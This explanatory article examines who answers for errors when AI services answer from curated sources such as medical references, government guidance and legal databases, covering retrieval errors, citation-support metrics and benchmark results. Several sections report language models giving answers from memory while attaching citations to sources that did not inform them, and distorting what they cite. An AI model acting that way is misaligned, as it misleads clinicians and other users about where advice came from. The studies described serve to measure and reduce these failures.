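# Who answers for what an AI system says when it answers from a curated source

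## How a system answers from a curated source, and who takes part

A curated source is a collection of texts that an institution has selected and checked, such as a medical reference, a law database, an encyclopedia or a government's guidance to the public. People used to search these collections and read what the editors had written. Since about 2023, publishers, technology companies and public bodies have also offered services that answer users' questions from the collections. A language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text) writes each answer, usually with links to the passages it used. The sentences in the answer are new, and no editor sees them before the user does.

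When such an answer is wrong, the publisher can point out that its page was correct, the company that runs the service can blame the model, the model's maker can blame how the company used it, and all of them can say they told the user to check. Which of these excuses holds depends a good deal on where in the process the error arose.

Most of these services use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches passages from a collection of texts and a language model then writes an answer with those passages as input. Lewis and Perez (2020), with colleagues at Facebook AI Research and University College London, introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and facts stored that way are hard to update or trace to a source. So the researchers connected the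 model to a searchable store of text that people can edit and cite.

Suppose a medical society publishes a medicines handbook and runs a service that answers questions from it. (The handbook and its medicine are invented.) The 2026 edition gives the dose of one medicine, a tablet, as 10 mg once daily, halved for patients with poor kidney function. The 2024 edition gave 20 mg. A nurse types in a question about the dose.

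### From the text to the answer

Long before the nurse asks a question, the operator, meaning the organisation that offers the service, cuts the texts into short passages, which engineers call chunks. A model can take in only so much text at once, and a short passage is easier to match to a precise question than a whole chapter. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, draws on roughly 700,000 passages, according to a technical record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025. These passages come from about 100,000 pages, which were left after a filter for personal data and unsuitable material was applied to the more than 700,000 pages on GOV.UK.

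A cut in the wrong place loses information. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) sort the errors of such systems into sixteen types in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. In one of their examples, the question is why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search missed the passage with the answer because it contained only the words "the country", and the name was in a different passage. Similarly, if the handbook's 10 mg falls in one passage and its kidney rule in the next, the system may never fetch the rule. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes one remedy used by the Government Digital Service, whose engineers cut pages along their headings and give the model the headings with each passage.

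The system then builds an index. A separate model, the embedding model, turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the nurse's question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the retriever looks for the passages nearest to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a passage's vector p:

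cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The operator chooses a number k, and the system keeps the k passages with the highest values.

This formula doesn't measure whether a passage is true or still in force. The handbook's 2024 and 2026 entries might differ in little more than a number, so their scores would be close and the old entry could easily rank first. The operator has to deal with that in other ways, such as removing the old edition from the index. The Government Digital Service weights search results by document type, partly to bring current content to the top, and DSIT describes a feed that sends a page to the index whenever someone publishes or updates it.

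Many systems add a reranker, a second model that compares each fetched passage with the question and drops those it ranks as less relevant. Sometimes it drops a passage the answer depends on. Leung and colleagues asked their test system which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The retriever found the passage with the eight-year sentence, but the reranker ranked it too low to pass on, so the system named the defendant who got four years.

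Next the system assembles the prompt, the text that the language model receives, from instructions, the question and the chosen passages. The instructions for GOV.UK Chat are to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance and, according to DSIT, to ignore the model's training data. The model cannot literally ignore that data, because it shaped all of the model's parameters. *AI Insights*, the UK government's guide to the method, explains that retrieval does not change those parameters. Such an instruction can make answers from memory rarer, but it does not rule them out.

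The model then writes the answer. It may leave out a condition stated in the passage, get a number wrong or wrongly combine two facts. It may also supply information that the passages don't contain. In one example from Leung and colleagues, the passages covered a company's affairs in 2018 but didn't mention fundraising that December. The correct response was that the passages didn't contain the answer, but the model replied that the company had raised no money.

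The last part of the process is citation. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish two ways of doing it. The model can write citations along with the answer, but these are also generated text and may be attached to the wrong sentence. Or the system can draft the answer first and then search for matching passages, but a link then shows only that the search found something resembling the sentence. Among research methods that rely on outside texts, 58% fetch evidence before writing and 18% look for it afterwards, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field. *C²-Cite* (2026) briefly describes another technique, which requires more computation and traces a finished answer back to its sources through signals inside the model.

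Newer systems do not always run through these steps once and in order. Igbekele and Daramola (2026), in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, review "agentic" designs, in which models route a question to different tools, divide the work among several workers, or grade a draft and send it back for revision. GOV.UK Chat uses a modest version of this grading, in which another language model screens each answer before the user sees it. These extra steps can catch errors but can also introduce new ones.

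### Five wrong answers from the handbook

The nurse's service can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Case | What the handbook contains | What the service answers | Where the error enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misprint | The 2026 edition prints 100 mg where the editors meant 10 mg | 100 mg once daily, with a link to the entry | In the handbook, before any of the steps |
| The old edition | 10 mg in the 2026 edition, 20 mg in the 2024 edition | 20 mg once daily, with a link to the 2024 entry | Indexing and retrieval |
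| The dropped condition | 10 mg once daily, halved in poor kidney function | 10 mg once daily, for a patient with poor kidney function | Splitting, retrieval or generation |
| The answer from memory | Nothing on the question | A dose that the model learned in training, with a link to the handbook | Generation and citation |
| The combined entries | Separate entries for two medicines | Advice on taking them together that neither entry gives | Generation |

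In the misprint case, every step of the system worked. Leung and colleagues leave faults in the texts themselves out of their classification because they wanted to study what goes wrong inside the system. When the model answers from memory, the dose may still be right, since the model may have learned it from another good reference, but the link is certainly wrong.

The nurse could not tell from the finished answer where the condition was dropped, so the table lists three possible places. People with full access to the system also find this hard to determine. Leung and colleagues manually reviewed 377 wrong answers from their test system and marked the earliest step that had failed. They attributed 161 to retrieval, 93 to generation, 77 to splitting and 46 to reranking. Their automatic classifier, which could use the system's intermediate results, agreed with them about the step in only 57.8%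 of cases and tended to assign retrieval failures to generation. So an operator who sincerely says "the model got it wrong" may be mistaken.

The classifier found no splitting errors in a second collection, which its makers had already divided by hand into self-contained paragraphs. This is somewhat reassuring for institutions with well-organized texts. Handbook entries are often nearly self-contained too, provided the kidney rule stays in the same paragraph as the dose.

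### The parties and their arrangements

Four parties take part in each of these answers. The source institution selects, checks and publishes the texts. The operator offers the answering service. It cuts up the texts, chooses the models, writes the instructions and designs the interface. The model provider is the company that trained the language model. The user asks the question and acts on the reply.

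One organisation can hold several of these roles. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service publishes the guidance and operates the chatbot, Anthropic provides the language model, and Amazon provides the embedding model and the computers. The 2025 trial admitted at most 2,000 users. In May 2026 the service began opening to everyone with the GOV.UK app. Users see links to the pages behind each answer and a reminder to check them. DSIT also states that the tool "does not replace official advice". Since the service draws only on official guidance, this disclaimer suggests that an institution may be unwilling to treat a model's rewording of its pages as equal to the pages.

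Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the medical reference UpToDate, likewise runs a service on its own texts. Some 7,600 clinical experts contribute to UpToDate, which covers about 10,000 topics. Greg Samios, head of the company's health division, told Chief Healthcare Executive (2024) that an earlier AI search feature gave "a word-for-word answer from UpToDate". In September 2025, Wolters Kluwer (2025) announced UpToDate Expert AI, which writes new text. According to the company's March 2026 brochure, *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model*, the system breaks a question into its elements, identifies the UpToDate content it needs, evaluates how relevant that content is and produces a "synthesized response". It uses more than 30 software agents and several language models, whose makers the company does not name in the brochure. Users can view the assumptions, sources and reasoning steps behind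 an answer.

The change from excerpt to synthesis matters for the five cases because a synthesised answer can merge two entries into a third piece of advice. A word-for-word excerpt cannot do this, though it can be out of date or omit a condition stated two paragraphs later. The company says that Expert AI draws "solely" on UpToDate content, but that assurance can cover only the passages the system fetches. The language models can still answer from what they learned in training. *Wolters Kluwer Acquires AgileMD for Up to $100M* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the publisher agreed in November 2026 to buy a company whose tools will help it build Expert AI into hospitals' record systems, bringing the service closer to the bedside.

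Other institutions license their texts to a separate operator. OpenEvidence, a company whose service answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, has made many such agreements. OpenEvidence (2025) announced one with NEJM Group, the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that gives the company everything the journal and four sister titles have published since 1990 "to inform answers". More than three decades of medical articles must include advice that later articles overturned, so the service risks answering from outdated advice. *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026) describes an agreement with another large publisher and mentions similar ones with Wiley and the JAMA Network. Springer Nature's terms provide for clear attribution and links to the original research. Neither announcement mentions a role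 for the journals' editors in checking the answers.

Licensing also adds to the roles involved. NEJM Group and the JAMA Network license their content to a second operator, the clinical software company Abridge (2026), so one article may pass through two systems, each with its own way of splitting the text, searching it and instructing the model. According to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, OpenEvidence now offers models under its own name, which may make it a model provider as well as an operator.

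A great many people rely on the result. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 950,000 American clinicians sent OpenEvidence 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. About a third of the questions concerned treatment, and between 35% and 88% of them, depending on the specialty, lay outside the clinician's own field, as the French-language site iamedicale.org notes in *OpenEvidence* (2026). Those are the users least likely to notice a dropped condition. (Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal that published it licenses content to the company.)

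Finally, an operator may use an institution's texts without any agreement, typically because its system searches the open web and uses what it finds. Encyclopaedia Britannica accused the AI search company Perplexity of this in a lawsuit in September 2025. An institution without an agreement has no contract that lets it correct the index, see the prompts or ask for records of the answers. It may first hear of an error from a reader who believes the institution made it.

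That reader has confused attribution, endorsement and answering for a statement. Attribution means saying which source a claim comes from. Endorsement means that an institution adopts a claim as its own view. Answering for a statement means having to justify it, correct it and, where the law says so, pay for the harm it does. In the answer from memory, the service attributes to the handbook a dose that the handbook's editors never endorsed. In the misprint example, the editors published the figure under their own name, but the operator that passed it on to the nurse may also have to answer for it.

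## Whether the cited source supports the answer

A nurse who sees a link under an answer will usually assume that the linked entry contains what the answer claims. When it does, the link is a supported citation, also called a correct citation in the research literature. Whether the entry supports the answer is the easiest of the disputed questions to settle, because anyone who has both texts can compare them, but a supported answer can still give the wrong dose.

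### What counts as support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave a definition on which later measures build. Suppose a system makes a statement s at time t and supplies the passages P with it. The statement is "attributable to identified sources" if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the following sentence:

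According to P, s.

An answer must be filled in from the question before anyone can test it against the source. If the nurse asks about a patient with poor kidney function and the service replies "10 mg once daily", the claim to test is that a patient with poor kidney function should take 10 mg once daily. Linguists call this filled-in version an explicature. The handbook contains the words "10 mg once daily", but it contradicts the explicature because it halves the dose for such patients.

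The definition allows inference. In one of the researchers' examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement being checked is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. No sentence in the source contains that total, but a reader who knows which films make up the trilogy can work it out. People will differ over how much background knowledge to allow.

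Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to reject an answer for misleading wording, missing context that mattered, or even a slight change of detail. Annotators did not have to judge whether the source was true or of good quality, which the researchers treat as a separate measurement. A dose copied exactly from a misprinted entry therefore counts as fully attributable.

### Scoring a whole answer

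An answer may contain a dozen statements with several links each. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned the idea of support into two scores for such answers. They did this as part of ALCE, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring method). Let C be the passages that an answer cites for a statement s, joined together, and let φ(C, s) be 1 if C implies s and 0 if it doesn't. Then

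recall(s) = 1 if the answer cites at least one passage for s and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

and the citation recall of the answer is the average over its statements. In other words, it is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. A citation c is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations manage without it:

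φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0.

Suppose the handbook service writes an answer with 10 statements and 12 citations, and the cited passages fully support 8 of the statements. Citation recall is 8/10, or 80%. The two unsupported statements have one citation each, and neither counts towards precision. Of the other 10 citations, one is irrelevant because another citation already supports the same statement. Citation precision is therefore 9/12, or 75%.

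Neither score reflects what an answer leaves out. If the service gives the standard dose and never mentions kidneys, ALCE records one supported statement and no fault. Gao and colleagues also found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, which is why ALCE also measures correctness and fluency.

Their results for particular models are now out of date. In 2023, about half the answers that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave to open-ended questions lacked full support. But the measures are still in use. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested their citation method on ALCE and used the same program to judge support.

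### How a program judges support

That program is an entailment model, a language model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether the first implies the second. It is fast and cheap to run, but it makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that it agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of judgements about whether a statement was fully supported and 77.6% of judgements about single citations. It also can't mark a citation as partly supporting a statement. If one link leads to the dose and another to an entry with both the dose and the kidney rule, the model counts the dose-only link as useless, though a nurse might find it useful.

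The alternative is to give a general language model the statement, the source and a scoring guide. This model can use a finer scale and take the question into account, but people have to check its judgments too, and some tasks remain hard for it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into excerpts from real legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5, working with search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were right, was only 55.0%. Together these figures imply that about three in five of its alarms were false. It caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings (a holding is what a court decided) but only 52.8% of wrong page references. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and newer models may do better. However, the researchers also found that a checker without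 a subscription often can't open the source, and a newer model doesn't solve that problem.

### What a support check catches in the handbook

| Case | Result of the check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The misprint | Passes | The entry contains 100 mg |
| The old edition | Passes | The 2024 entry contains 20 mg |
| The dropped condition | Fails if the checker has the nurse's full question and the whole entry | The entry halves the dose for this patient |
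| The answer from memory | Fails | The linked entry contains no such dose |
| The combined entries | Fails | The two entries together do not imply the advice |

The dropped condition is the least certain of these to be caught. If the operator's software split the kidney rule into a separate passage, and the checker compares "10 mg once daily" with the passage the model received, the answer will pass. An operator who wants to catch this error has to check against the whole entry and include the patient in the statement being checked.

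An answer that the model gave from memory would pass a check against the handbook if the handbook happened to contain the same dose. The link would then be a post-rationalised citation, which supports a claim that the model did not take from it.

In the misprint and old-edition cases, clicking the link makes matters worse, because the nurse finds the same wrong number in the source and stops worrying. Catching the old edition takes a broader standard. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes one for law, which requires the citation to be real and the source to have authority for the claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and with the right status. A medical version would ask whether the edition is in force and whether the entry covers this kind of patient. It would still miss the misprint, which is in the current edition, so someone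 has to compare the entry with other evidence.

### Legal research assistants

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both sell assistants that answer from their own databases, and by early 2024 both were promoting them as a remedy for "hallucinations", false or invented statements by language models. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this claim on 202 legal questions, including bar exam questions, questions about overturned cases and disagreements between courts, and questions with a false premise. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, to guard against choosing ones they knew the assistants would fail.

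Thomson Reuters turned down three requests to test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and granted access only after the researchers had released results for other products. LexisNexis forbids automated queries, so someone had to paste each question into the chat window.

The researchers graded the answers by hand. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and had valid citations, and incomplete if the assistant refused or gave no citation for its key claims. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim.

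| Assistant (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), from the legal research site LLRX, recounts that GPT-4, which had no documents to work from, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. So retrieval from a curated source helped, but much less than advertised.

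Some answers directly contradicted the cases they cited. The Westlaw assistant cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and the *Lopez* citation met that promise in a narrow sense, since the link led to a real case.

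These rates are not comparable with ALCE scores because Magesh and colleagues used a stricter standard of support. They counted a citation as bad if the case was overruled or came from the wrong jurisdiction, even when its text contained the claim. By that standard, a citation to the handbook's old edition would also be bad. Applying the standard also takes legal judgement. Another grader who re-marked 48 answers agreed with the first label 85.4% of the time.

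The study also estimates where the errors arose. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw assistant's hallucinations, often when the search had found relevant documents. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's. These attributions are informed guesses, because the researchers could see which documents each search returned but not which passages the model received.

The products had changed by the time Magesh and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises reading the results with caution. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the broader point that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time.

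### Newer legal tests

The most favourable recent results come from *VLAIR* (2025), a study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to three specialised legal assistants (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to practising lawyers who could use any tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. On a weighted score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products scored between 74% and 78% and the lawyers 69%.

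The specialised legal products were no more accurate than ChatGPT, at about 80% each where they gave a response. They cited better sources, scoring six points higher on average for authority. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that required the most recent guidance, because it searched the open web while the legal products often kept to their own databases. A curated collection therefore protects against outdated sources only if somebody keeps it current.

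Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw appears in these results, and *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer. The scores probably describe those four products fairly, but they shouldn't be used to judge the market as a whole.

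The two large publishers did much worse in a test they could not withdraw from. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. The Westlaw tool answered yes far too often. Asked whether Alaska may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it answered yes and cited provisions on other matters. Lexis+ AI answered no too often and found only 29% of the laws that existed. The questions were hard, and Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query forced the researchers to cut the accompanying explanations. All the participants in the Vals AI study also had trouble with its one fifty-state question.

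The answer key for this test had gaps, even though government attorneys spend more than six months compiling the survey it came from. Of the 181 apparent false positives from STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped to build, 135 were real provisions that the attorneys had missed. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not recalculate the commercial tools' scores, but only 5 of 47 sampled apparent false positives from Westlaw turned out to be right, so its score would probably not rise much.

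Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula that applies only to years beginning before October 2000, and STARA offered it as an answer. An operator can delete the 2024 edition of a handbook, but current texts can also contain expired rules.

Courts now regularly see sources cited for claims they don't support. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 933 in which someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Most such incidents seem to involve general chatbots, but one person whose filings came before a federal court in October 2026 admitted relying on Westlaw's AI for legal propositions without checking them.

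### Medical references

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated method. A language model writes a question from a medical text. The model under test answers in two or three sentences and must link to a credible source for every medical fact. Another prompt splits the answer into separate facts, and the method compares each one with the linked pages. One version of GPT-4 in the test could search the web.

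According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, working links did not guarantee full support, even when the model had retrieval. The article also separates three questions about a medical citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for this patient and this decision. SourceCheckup deals with support. Adequacy depends on factors such as the date, study design and population, which an editor of the handbook would normally consider when writing an entry.

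Splitting an answer into single facts matters because a long answer can be mostly right and still contain errors. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* also takes this approach, because medical answers built on retrieved documents can still contain false statements, and users have no easy way to trace and correct individual claims.

SourceCheckup tested older general models that found their own sources, so its results can't be applied to UpToDate Expert AI or OpenEvidence. But an outsider could use its method to test those services, given permission to send enough questions and access to the cited pages.

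### Good sources and accurate reporting

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, May 2026) found little sign that systems that choose good sources also report them accurately. The researchers put 11,200 questions from 28 online communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, to ten models with web search from five companies. They then downloaded the cited pages and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, grade 761,495 citations. Its grades agreed well with those of human annotators on samples of 200.

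Each citation got a score from 1 to 5 on three scales, and a 1 or 2 counted as a failure. The first scale measured whether the answer reflected the source. The second measured whether that type of source suited the subject, so a personal blog might be suitable for cooking but not for medicine. The third measured whether the page's purpose fit the question's, so a promotional page cited for a factual question would score badly. The results showed that 30.6% of citations distorted their source, 27.1% came from an unsuitable type of source, and 5.1% had a conflict of purpose.

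Models that chose better sources often did not report them well. GPT-5 drew 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable types of source but distorted 42.3% of what it cited. A Claude Haiku model drew 30.1% from unsuitable types and distorted 12.3%. Across all the citations, 0.42% failed on all three scales, which is about the rate expected by chance.

These findings concern the open web, where a publisher's editors have not chosen the texts. A service built on the handbook has already settled the type of source, but GPT-5's result suggests that this may guarantee little about the wording of the answer. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the researchers could download only 58.3% of the cited addresses, and a badly captured page could make an accurate answer look like a distortion. Even in a curated collection, the purpose of the source still matters. If the nurse asks about a child and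 the entry is for adults, the answer is unsafe even though the source is reputable and the quotation may be exact.

Seo and colleagues attribute most of the differences in quality to the company providing the service rather than to the individual model, and they suspect that the search systems are the cause. Each company supplied both the search and the models, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. Still, the finding gives operators a reason to test their whole service instead of relying on the model's reputation.

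### When the collection has no answer

Sometimes the collection doesn't cover the question, as in the example where the handbook has nothing on it and the service answers from memory. The service should then tell the nurse that it found nothing. Models often don't do this, partly because ordinary tests give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know". In the Vals AI study, ChatGPT sometimes said it could not find a particular judgment or law, then answered from its own knowledge anyway.

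Demir's test resembles asking a question that the collection doesn't answer. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion and five possible holdings for the case it cited. In 1,670 of them, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of the listed holdings". Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. These were mostly cheaper models on low reasoning settings, and they chose from a list instead of searching a database, so the figures don't describe any legal product. But a model faces much the same problem when a retriever always returns the nearest passages, even if none of them contains the answer.

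Caution can also lead a system to leave questions unanswered when a right answer exists. Demir also tried "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the items that had no right one. But it also declined to choose in 26% of the items that did have one, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8%. In the 2024 legal study, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on articles by the company's own lawyers, similarly left 62% of questions without a complete answer. Nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinated.

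When to decline depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an unnecessary refusal. Demir counts a refusal as a cost of 1 when an answer was available, and a wrong citation as a cost of k. Suppose that the best passage is right with probability p, and that otherwise the collection contains no answer. Answering then has an expected cost of k(1 − p), and declining has an expected cost of p. The system should answer only if

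p > k / (k + 1)

If the two errors are equally bad (k = 1), the threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer is ten times worse (k = 10), the threshold is about 91%. For a dangerous medicine, k could reasonably be 100, which gives a threshold of 99%. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research. For a medicines handbook, the editors probably know better than the operator's engineers which mistakes could kill someone.

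The formula also needs a trustworthy p, which a model's stated confidence may not provide. A simpler safeguard is to accept an answer only when two different models agree and to send the rest to a person. In Demir's test, requiring a decision model to agree with the best generative model halved the number of wrong citations. A service that nurses use at night may have nobody to send the rest to. It would then have to show the nurses the nearest entries and make clear that it has not answered the question.

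## Whether the answer came from the cited source

The service gives the nurse the answer "10 mg once daily" and links to the 2026 entry, which lists that dose. The model may have taken the dose from the entry, or it may have produced it from its training and then attached the link. The nurse would see the same answer either way.

### Support and influence

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage helped cause the model to produce the statement. A post-rationalised citation meets the first two conditions but not the third.

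*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it helped to cause it. The paper defines contribution for training data by asking how a model would have answered if it had been trained without a given text. An appendix extends the idea to texts in the prompt by asking how the model would have answered without the passage. Corroboration is a relation between two texts, whichever model wrote the answer, but contribution also depends on the model, and nobody can establish it just by reading the texts.

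A source can also contribute to a statement it does not corroborate. In the dropped-condition case, the model took the 10 mg dose from the entry, but the entry halves that dose for this patient.

| | The passage influenced the answer | The passage had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the answer | Faithful citation | Post-rationalised citation |
| It does not support the answer | A misreading, such as the dropped condition | A link to an entry without the claim, such as the answer from memory |

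Wallat and colleagues consider citations unfaithful by design when a system adds them after writing the answer. For their experiment, they chose a model that reads the passages first and writes its own citations, because it was more likely to cite what it used.

### Planting words to attract a citation

That model, Command R+, has 104 billion parameters, and the company Cohere trained it to answer from retrieved passages. The researchers gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage that gave no evidence for the claim, and asked the question again.

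When the model repeated its original statement in the reruns, it cited the doctored passage for it 12% of the time if the passage came from an unrelated page, 57% if the passage was relevant but the first answer hadn't cited it, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else. Later papers repeat the 57% as a rate of unfaithful citation, but it comes from a test that the researchers designed to provoke the behaviour. The model may also have read the answer in the original passage and attached the wrong citation, so the test doesn't show that the answers came from memory.

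Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also measured how often the model cites the passage when nobody has planted anything in it, a control that the original lacked. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

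The control matters a great deal for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, but without planting it cited them in 100%, because the researchers had picked them for being cited. The original 55% may be inflated for the same reason. For relevant passages that the first answer had not cited, the control rate is zero, so the whole effect comes from the planted words. The planted words attracted the citation for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia result as about one citation in seven, which fits two of the three sets.

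They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. Two, Search-R1 and ReSearch, did about as badly as the original model. The third, R-Search, did slightly worse, though the difference was clear only on the web-text questions, where it was three percentage points. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven points. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since citing the wrong passage didn't reduce an agent's reward in training. However, the agents could not run their own searches in the test, so they may cite differently in normal use.

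Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the doctored passage could also count as following the prompt. The passage does contain the planted words, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. They have not checked by hand how often this reading fits. It seems weak in the Ledger case, because the four planted words don't say which part he plays.

### Changing the facts in the passages

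A more direct test is to make the passages disagree with the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) look for a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question. They replace it everywhere in the passages with a false value and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original, it used its memory. They discard cases where it gives neither.

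For example, they changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952 in every passage. The model still wrote 1977, which is correct, and cited three passages. In another case it wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967, because the altered passages gave that year. Only the second answer is faithful by the researchers' definition.

The researchers tested six models on 800 questions each. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. An earlier version of the test gave much higher figures because the researchers had forgotten to change the titles of the passages, so a model could read the true year there and appear to be using its memory. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, for example, the earlier figure was 18.7% instead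 of 8.2%.

The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is right to reject a passage that dates a 1977 film to the nineteenth century. Abbas and colleagues therefore say that the test really measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and that the smallest change comes closest to measuring where a claim came from. Results in older experiments also varied with how the false passage was made. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time in a study that only swapped names in a passage, and followed the passage 96% of the time in one that used fluently written false passages.

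More fundamentally, the test cannot show whether an answer in the original run came from the passages or the model's memory. The two agreed in that run, and the test shows only which one the model follows when they disagree. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the answer without any passages for 220 of the claims, and for 191 of those it followed the altered passage. It may still have answered some of those 191 from memory in the original run, so the true share of answers from memory could be a good deal higher than the measured share.

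The finding about citations is more robust. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. A link under the handbook answer therefore gives the nurse almost no information about where the dose came from.

### Newer models

Command R+ and the six small models that Abbas and colleagues tested all date from 2024. The trend within the Qwen family suggests that larger models might answer from memory more often, but the researchers haven't tested this. An operator could test any model it uses by changing the passages and asking again, which requires no access to the model's inner workings.

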